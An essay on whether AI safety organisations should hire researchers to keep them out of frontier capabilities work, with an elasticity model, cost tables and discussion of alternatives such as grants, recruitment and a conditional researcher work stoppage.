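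Ellen's argument is strongest where safety methods make better products. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems using people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. A later version of that method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, has defended the work partly by arguing that others would soon have developed something similar, which may well be true but is hard to check.

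His argument is weaker for interpretability research. Several of the best-known advances in capabilities came from other kinds of research. Google researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, largely to make better use of chips that do many calculations at once. In 2022 DeepMind improved the training of large models by working out how much more text they needed for their size. Interpretability could produce similar gains as it improves, but so far working directly on capabilities has looked like a much easier way to get them.

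The careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even outside the safety teams, can be the best career step for some people, and that it had explained why in a long article. Ellen objected that its job board sends people straight to the labs' vacancies, so many applicants will never see the article or its warnings. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had complained about, a software job that seemed more focused on capabilities than it had at first. His proposal to link to the warnings next to every lab vacancy would take little effort and help readers whichever side is right.

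Another commenter thought that refusing a lab job would achieve nothing, because the company would hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety. They believed that concerned employees gradually change their colleagues' minds, and may do this better from a capabilities team, where people can't dismiss them as being paid to worry. Someone else asked Ellen whether it would really be better to have less capable people in these jobs. He replied that it can be limiting to consider only one person's decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending the labs, the labs would also lose the respectability those recommendations give them, and he would rather see less talented people take the jobs.

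Later events support parts of both positions. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which fits Ellen's warning about commercial pressure. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. They could describe those companies' practices from experience, which someone who had refused to work there could not have done.

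Which job someone takes matters a good deal. A researcher who tests whether a model could help with a biological weapon contributes much less to the product than one who makes the model follow instructions more reliably, though both may be listed as safety researchers. MATS says that more than 200 of its alumni work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but it does not break this number down by company or team. Someone who accepts Ellen's argument would have to subtract an unknown number of these alumni from the 80%.

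## Should safety organisations hire people to keep them out of capabilities research?

The idea that AI safety organisations should hire people to keep them out of capabilities research comes from a few comments on a blog post. In the post, *Request* (spring 2023), Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked everyone who directly and deliberately pushes the frontier of AI capabilities to stop. He did not want a permanent halt, and he exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes helps capabilities as a side effect.

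One reader replied that they were struggling to find a job in AI safety, "especially outside of the US". If they failed, they saw an obvious alternative in joining an AI company, learning there, and moving into safety later. They thought the request clearly ruled out working on OpenAI's next model, but asked whether it also ruled out building the company's web pages, running infrastructure at a smaller company such as Cohere, or working for a hedge fund that invests in AI. Someone advised them to work on products that use existing models, and to avoid even web and infrastructure jobs at companies that advance the frontier.

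Another commenter took the job-seeker's trouble as a sign that alignment research was funding-constrained. They argued that technical alignment organisations should, at a minimum, engage in "massive labor hording" to keep talent out of capabilities work. Someone else replied that this was "game-theoretically pretty bad" because it would reward people for threatening to work on capabilities. Based on conversations in the field, they expected some people to actually make such threats. The proposer agreed that incentives mattered and suggested paying people slightly less than their market value. They also wondered how many people could learn to program well enough for capabilities research but would have job prospects poor enough to make them want to game the system.

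One person's failed job search is weak evidence of a funding constraint, since employers with unspent money also turn people away. But the commenter was probably right that money was short in 2023, after the collapse of FTX. A participant in *alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a discussion from that year, wanted new funders, partly because Coefficient Giving already seemed to have too few staff to evaluate grants. Donors now have several times as much money to give, so they could afford labour hoarding more easily than in 2023, and lack of money explains less of the applicants' trouble finding work.

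### What economists mean by labour hoarding

In economics, a firm hoards labour when it keeps more workers than it needs for its current output. A carmaker whose orders fall by 20% for six months may keep its whole workforce, because finding and training replacements later would cost more than paying the idle workers for six months. The carmaker already knows these workers, and it benefits from having kept them when orders recover.

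A safety organisation that hoarded labour would hire new people, perhaps with no prospect of enough work for them, and the benefit would come from the capabilities research they didn't do elsewhere. This resembles a company buying up a scarce material so that its rivals have to pay more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. This strategy works best when nobody can produce much more of the material. But universities train new machine-learning engineers every year, and an engineer can resign, so a donor would have to keep paying for as long as they wanted to keep her out of a lab.

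### How many people would it keep out?

Suppose safety organisations hire N people, and a share p of them would otherwise have worked on capabilities. The labs lose Np candidates. But the scheme may also lead some people to prepare for capabilities jobs, hoping that a safety organisation will pay them to stay away. If it creates e new capabilities candidates per hire, the labs' net loss is N(p − e) candidates.

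The labs will partly make up this loss by raising pay to attract other people. How much of it they can make up depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to do capabilities research when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage fall in the number of researchers the labs want to employ when pay rises by 1%.

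If the labs employ L researchers and raise pay by a small fraction r, they attract about L × S × r more people and cut about L × D × r posts. Pay stops rising when the two together equal the missing candidates:

L × r × (S + D) = N(p − e)

Employment falls only by the posts that the labs cut, L × D × r. Solving the first equation for r and putting the result in gives:

fall in capabilities employment = N(p − e) × D ÷ (D + S)

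The last part, D ÷ (D + S), measures how hard the missing people are to replace. If the labs want the same number of researchers whatever the salary, D is zero and hoarding only raises salaries. If nobody else could do the work at any salary, S is zero and every missing candidate leaves a post empty.

In an invented example, safety organisations hire 100 people at $200,000 a year each, with p = 0.3, e = 0.05, D = 0.5 and S = 1. The labs lose 30 candidates and gain 5, then replace two-thirds of the net loss of 25, so capabilities employment falls by about 8.3 people. The scheme costs $20 million a year, or $2.4 million a year for each person fewer in capabilities research.

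If the labs employ 10,000 capabilities researchers at $500,000 each, pay has to rise by only about 0.17%, or $830 a person, to restore the balance. That adds about $8 million to the labs' wage bill, before any saving on the lost posts. The charity's spending therefore gives capabilities researchers a small raise.

The table shows what happens to the 100 hires under other assumptions. Supply elasticity stays at 1 throughout.

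| p | e | D | Change in capabilities researchers | Cost per researcher kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 8.3 fewer | $2.4M |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.3 fewer | $8.8M |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 fewer | $6M |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.7 fewer | $12M |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.7 more | Scheme backfires |

If people are more likely to end up in capabilities research after a safety organisation hires them than if it had turned them down, the donor pays to enlarge the capabilities workforce. The careers of former MATS fellows suggest that someone who is turned down has about a 10% chance of going into capabilities research, but nobody has followed rejected applicants, and the chance could be much higher for excellent engineers.

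Nobody seems to have measured either elasticity for capabilities researchers. I would guess that D is low at the frontier labs, because they spend so much on computing that slightly higher salaries are unlikely to stop a project. S is probably high for junior engineers, since many people want those jobs, and low for experienced researchers, since higher salaries can't produce more of them within a year. If S is 0.2 instead of 1 in the first example, employment falls by about 18 people. But if those researchers cost $500,000 each instead of $200,000, keeping each one out still costs $2.8 million.

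The formula counts people, not the work they do. A lab that hires its second choice keeps the same number of staff but may lose a little quality. The loss is probably tiny for a junior job with hundreds of good applicants, but it could be large for the few people who can lead a new line of research. Hoarding would therefore affect the labs most if it targeted the people who are most expensive to hire.

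Even the favourable case has very little effect relative to the size of the labs. Glass.ai found more than 11,000 employees at four of them. If half work on capabilities, 8.3 fewer people is a reduction of 0.15%. If progress depended only on staff numbers, which it surely doesn't, the $20 million would delay a year's progress by about 13 hours. Reducing those companies' capabilities staff by 1% would require about 660 hires, costing $132 million a year. Coefficient Giving could pay for that, but the hires would outnumber the 604 people doing technical safety work in McAleese's 2025 count.

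Not everyone wants that delay. One commenter on *Request* wrote that an altruist should try to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, which is different from delaying powerful AI. Another thought that holding AI back was antisocial because it prolongs misery that AI could end. On that view, keeping a researcher out of capabilities work does harm.

### Rewarding people for threatening to join a lab

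Hoarding costs least per person kept out when the organisation hires only people who would otherwise join a capabilities team. To identify them, it needs evidence of what applicants would otherwise do. The obvious evidence is a job offer from a lab, so applicants have a reason to get one. Trying harder to raise p is therefore likely to raise e as well.

Hiring people to keep them out of capabilities research could increase capabilities employment even if most of the people who respond to the policy would rather work on safety. Suppose 50 people spend a year learning to train large models so that a safety organisation will take seriously their threat to join a lab, and it hires 20 of them. The other 30 now have the skills to work at a lab and have spent a year getting used to the idea, so some will probably accept a job at one.

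The proposer doubts that many people would behave like this. That doubt is reasonable for San Francisco, where a programmer good enough for a frontier lab usually has other well-paid options, but less convincing for Lagos or Buenos Aires, where an equally good programmer may earn a fraction of an American salary. A scheme that paid $200,000 to anyone in these cities who could show that a lab wanted them would be very attractive.

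Paying slightly below market value weakens the incentive to seek a lab offer as leverage, since anyone with an offer could earn more by accepting it. But someone who would refuse the lab job anyway still gains. If she earns $100,000 now and gets an offer of $400,000, a safety organisation that pays 95% of her market value will give her $380,000, so she gains $280,000 a year from an offer she never meant to take.

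The organisation could avoid this by paying everyone the same, but then it has to either pay high salaries or hire people who would not have joined a lab anyway. Suppose 200 people apply, and 30 of them have lab offers of $400,000. At a salary of $380,000, nearly all 200 might accept. If the organisation can't tell who has an offer and picks 100 at random, it hires about 15 of the 30 and spends $38 million, or about $2.5 million per person drawn away from a lab. At $200,000, perhaps only five of the 30 would still want the job. The organisation then picks 100 of the remaining 175 applicants, hires about three of the five, and spends $20 million, or about $7 million per person drawn away. The lower salary nearly triples the cost per person, before accounting for labs replacing the people they lose.

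A simpler safeguard is to judge applicants only by the safety work they could do and ignore their outside offers. Applicants then gain nothing by threatening to take a capabilities job, so e should be close to zero. But this is ordinary hiring, and any effect on the labs is a side benefit.

### What would the hires do?

In the invented example, the 100 hires would need 25 senior supervisors if each supervised four juniors. The field is already short of senior people, so the scheme would either take supervision away from other juniors or leave many of its own staff without any. Bored engineers are also likely to leave, and two years at a safety organisation may make them more attractive to labs. If 30 of the 100 would have gone straight into capabilities research, and 40 go there after two years in the scheme, the donor has paid to delay 30 people by two years and to send ten more into capabilities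 research.

Some hires will do useful safety work, which should be counted separately. Suppose a donor values each hire's work at $150,000 a year, after subtracting the cost of supervision. The 100 hires then produce $15 million of value for $20 million. Only the remaining $5 million is the cost of keeping people out of capabilities research, so in the first case in the table, the cost per missing researcher falls from $2.4 million to $600,000. If each hire's work is worth at least $200,000 a year, the hiring is justified without the hoarding argument.

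The same sums show how much the effect on the labs should influence an ordinary hiring decision. If a donor would pay $1 million a year to have one fewer capabilities researcher, each hire is worth an extra $83,000 under the table's first set of assumptions. The donor should then accept someone who costs $200,000 and does safety work worth only $117,000. With p = 0.1 and e = 0.05, which seems closer to the little evidence there is, the extra value is about $17,000. That could reasonably decide between two nearly equal candidates, but it doesn't justify mass hiring.

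Ellen's warning that safety research can give capabilities teams ideas applies to these hires too. A commenter on *Request* gave the example of the evaluation group that later became METR. Its tests of whether GPT-4 could act on its own appeared in OpenAI's report on the model, and may have inspired the people who built AutoGPT, an early program for running language models as agents. The commenter thought this sped up the development of such programs by a few weeks at most, because others were building similar tools, and that the benefits of the tests far outweighed this effect.

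Another commenter claimed that interpretability research had contributed almost nothing to capabilities, and asked for a counterexample. Someone offered Hyena Hierarchy, a 2023 design for models that can handle much longer texts, whose paper cites some of Anthropic's papers. This is weak evidence, because a citation doesn't show that the design depended on that research. The commenter who asked also proposed testing whether a new method improves general performance as well as safety. A large hiring scheme would need such checks, since it would put less experienced people on projects with less supervision.

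### Would the labs lose their most conscientious staff?

People who apply to safety organisations are probably more worried about AI than the average applicant to a lab, so if hoarding works, it changes who works at the labs as well as how many do. *Devil's Advocate*, a May 2023 reply to Soares, argues that asking thoughtful people to avoid a dangerous field can slow or stop it if it has very few contributors, but mainly leaves it with less thoughtful staff once enough people work there to keep it going. The post argues that AI had already passed this point. Its author, like one of Ellen's critics, wanted conscientious people to join the labs.

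Suppose ten people in a lab team of 50 would object to a rushed release, and a safety organisation hires five of them. The lab replaces three of the five with people who don't share their worries. The team is only 4% smaller, but the number of likely objectors has halved.

One reader of *Devil's Advocate* replied that conscientious people are no better than others at producing aligned AI. They might be more willing to refuse, but the companies employ them to build it, and anyone who refused would lose the job. Another reader thought the answer depends on whether small improvements at a company such as OpenAI could make a difference, and that staff should spend their time elsewhere if the company is certain to fail whatever they do.

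The first reply seems too strong, since employees can also delay a release, report a problem or demand more testing without refusing all work. But their influence is limited. In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US military over its refusal to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting that refusal, but the government still labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract.

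Hiring safety-minded people to keep them out of capabilities research could give those who remain available to labs more bargaining power. If a lab wants such staff, for their skills or to reassure colleagues, a smaller supply should force it to offer better terms, such as more computing for safety research. A lab that doesn't care about having them will hire others. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and both would be small if safety organisations hired only a few people for this reason.

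### AI agents and the value of a missing researcher

The case for hiring people to keep them out of capabilities research assumes that this research needs people, but AI agents now do a growing part of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

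Where an AI agent can replace a junior researcher, a lab that loses a candidate can buy more computing instead of raising pay. This raises D, because labs cut hiring more sharply when pay rises. With D = 2 and S = 1, the 25 missing candidates would reduce employment by about 17 people instead of 8. The scheme would look twice as successful by headcount, but progress might hardly slow because agents would be doing the work.

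AI agents could strengthen the case for hiring senior researchers to keep them out of capabilities research. Employers already value these researchers more because of agents. If one researcher directs agents that do as much work as four more people, a lab that loses her and can't replace her loses five people's work. But most rejected applicants are not that senior, so agents probably weaken the case for hiring the people who are available for this reason.

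The case for hiring researchers to keep them out of capabilities work also depends on how much progress relies on computing power. A reader of *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggested that progress may come to depend more on the amount of resources than on the researchers. The proposal's author replied that the labs still need their researchers, but accepted that researchers may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. A donor who starts a hoarding scheme now would therefore be paying salaries for several years to withhold researchers whom the labs may need less each year.

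### Cheaper alternatives for people without a safety job

Advising people to work on applications of existing AI costs a donor almost nothing. An engineer who builds software for hospitals is as much out of capabilities research as one on a charity's payroll, although she adds to the demand for AI models and may not stay. A donor could pay for career advice and introductions to such employers. The labs would still replace her, but if this support cost perhaps $10,000 a person and changed as many people's decisions as a $200,000 salary, keeping one researcher out would cost a twentieth as much.

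The critic of hoarding preferred grants for independent researchers and students instead. Technical alignment is hard to study as a main subject at university, and the closest degrees and jobs often lead towards capabilities. People therefore have to choose between learning what will get them a job and learning alignment in their spare time. The critic also thought that the field loses good academics who dislike risk, because few funders support independent work and their support is temporary.

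A grant for studying alignment gives nobody a reason to threaten to join a lab, and it costs less than a salary (about $60,000 a year if it matches the MATS stipend). But it suits people who can work alone and live with uncertainty. One founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2023 that almost nobody with a family or an existing career would take that risk, and had the impression that women were more reluctant than men.

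This founder proposed starting more organisations. Judging from applications to Apollo and to fellowships, the founder guessed that the field had two to 20 times as many potential contributors as places. The lower figure was for people who could do useful work within a month, and the higher figure was for people who would need up to half a year with decent mentoring. Funders could offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 a person to do research for about a year. Even if more than half of these groups failed, the founder expected little loss, because many of their members would otherwise not contribute to safety and some might join capabilities teams.

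Twenty such groups would employ 100 people for $10 million to $30 million a year, about the same as in the hoarding example. Unlike in that example, each group would have to present a plausible research plan and could close if the plan failed. Small groups also couldn't train models anywhere near the frontier, which limits one way they might advance capabilities.

The proposal is weakest on supervision, because the most experienced mentors often have well-paid jobs at labs. The founder replied that many fairly junior people could already lead a group of three to ten, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. Some of them may be able to lead, but if a funder supports groups without good leaders, the proposal becomes another way of paying people who have nobody to guide them. The founder had also just started an organisation and admitted to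 being biased.

### Recruiting people who already work on capabilities

Other proposals target current capabilities researchers, for whom p is close to 1. In 2022 a behavioural scientist proposed persuading as many of them as possible to move into safety until someone solved the alignment problem. The plan relied on individual conversations, on newcomers mentoring further newcomers, and on making safety work more prestigious. The scientist compared capabilities research to burning fossil fuels, which pays well but has lost prestige, and hoped that a similar shift in prestige would draw AI researchers to safety even if safety organisations didn't match the labs' salaries.

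A critic pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended one machine-learning conference in 2019, and that several prominent researchers had discussed AI risk for dozens of hours without changing their minds. An organised campaign could also seem strange or unethical to the researchers, or give reckless people the idea of racing to build powerful AI. A supporter answered that fewer than 1,000 people at a few companies and universities were responsible for most progress, which would make the task much smaller. Both agreed that it would help to develop better arguments and test them more.

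The critic also questioned whether drawing people away from capabilities was the main benefit. If each doubling of effort in a field brings the same amount of progress, the effect of a move depends on the percentage change in each field's workforce. Moving one person from a capabilities field of 10,000 to a safety field of 1,000 shrinks the first by 0.01% and enlarges the second by 0.1%. By this reasoning, about nine-tenths of the change comes from the extra safety work, so organisations should recruit whoever would do that work best, whether they come from a lab or a physics department. The assumption is rough, but it is a better guide than giving the loss and the gain equal weight.

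*Convincing All Capability Researchers* (2022) discusses a much more expensive way to change minds. Donors would pay each of the world's 1,000 most respected AI researchers $1 million to spend three months on alignment, and offer another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. The proposal assumes they would fail, and the intended benefit is that failing would convince them and their colleagues that the problem is hard. One commenter knew of no earlier case of paying people to do research in order to change their minds, since existing grants went to people who already took the problem seriously.

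The payments alone would total $1 billion for 250 researcher-years, or $4 million per researcher per year. That is more than the $2.4 million in the hoarding example, but the money would go to the people who are hardest to replace, and any change of mind might last after the payments stopped.

Readers objected that the researchers might decide they had solved alignment without understanding what makes it hard, and that even experts disagree about what counts as progress. One suggestion was to let a panel of judges decide by majority vote, and to let participants discuss ideas with the judges throughout the three months. Employers would also object to losing their best staff for that long. One reader proposed spreading the absences over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time, which would help the labs keep working but also reduce any slowdown.

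A smaller trial would avoid risking the whole $1 billion. Readers suggested doing it well with the 50 most influential researchers, or starting with one to five people at $500,000 each. One warned against using up the money of "good-natured people like Sam Bankman-Fried", whose company collapsed later that year. Another argued that a sceptic who hadn't thought much about the subject might need only about ten hours of honest debate, and that one who had might hold the same opinion after three months of research. Ten hours of conversation costs little, so it makes sense to try that first.

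### A conditional work stoppage

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that capabilities researchers pause their capabilities work together, without a safety organisation hiring them. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough employees at every frontier lab promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The author was inspired by biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms made of mirror images of the usual molecules of life, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

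The condition addresses the problem that a researcher who leaves alone risks her career while the lab hires someone else. If 1,000 leave at once, no lab can quickly find that many experienced replacements, so S is close to zero for a few months. Three months without them would remove 250 researcher-years. The hoarding scheme would need $600 million to remove as many, at $2.4 million each. Donors could make it easier to take part by replacing lost pay, which at $500,000 a year would cost $125,000 a person, or $125 million in total. However, the labs might recover much of the lost work afterwards, and agents could continue some of it in the meantime.

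The pledge would begin with a survey to find out whether researchers would sign any version of it. A website would then verify signatories' employment, keep their names secret until the condition was met, and publish only the number of signatories at each lab, without naming the labs. The author had no way to verify employment without some risk that an employer would find out. Signatories could lose their jobs, and foreigners on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny.

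Requiring signatures from every lab gives the most reluctant one a veto. The draft list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the threshold were 50 people at each, 500 signatures at OpenAI would have no effect as long as DeepSeek had 49. Leaving a lab out is also risky. One reader estimated that the companies they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause without xAI's staff could put xAI in the lead.

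The author could not organise the pledge and offered it to anyone who wanted to. The survey would be useful even without the pledge, since it could show how many capabilities researchers would rather stop and what prevents them. If many want to leave but can't afford to, a fund could support them for their first year outside the labs. It would reach people who certainly work on capabilities, whereas a safety organisation can't know whether the applicants it hoards would otherwise do so. But the fund should pay well below lab salaries and support only people employed before its announcement, or it too would give outsiders a reason to join a lab.
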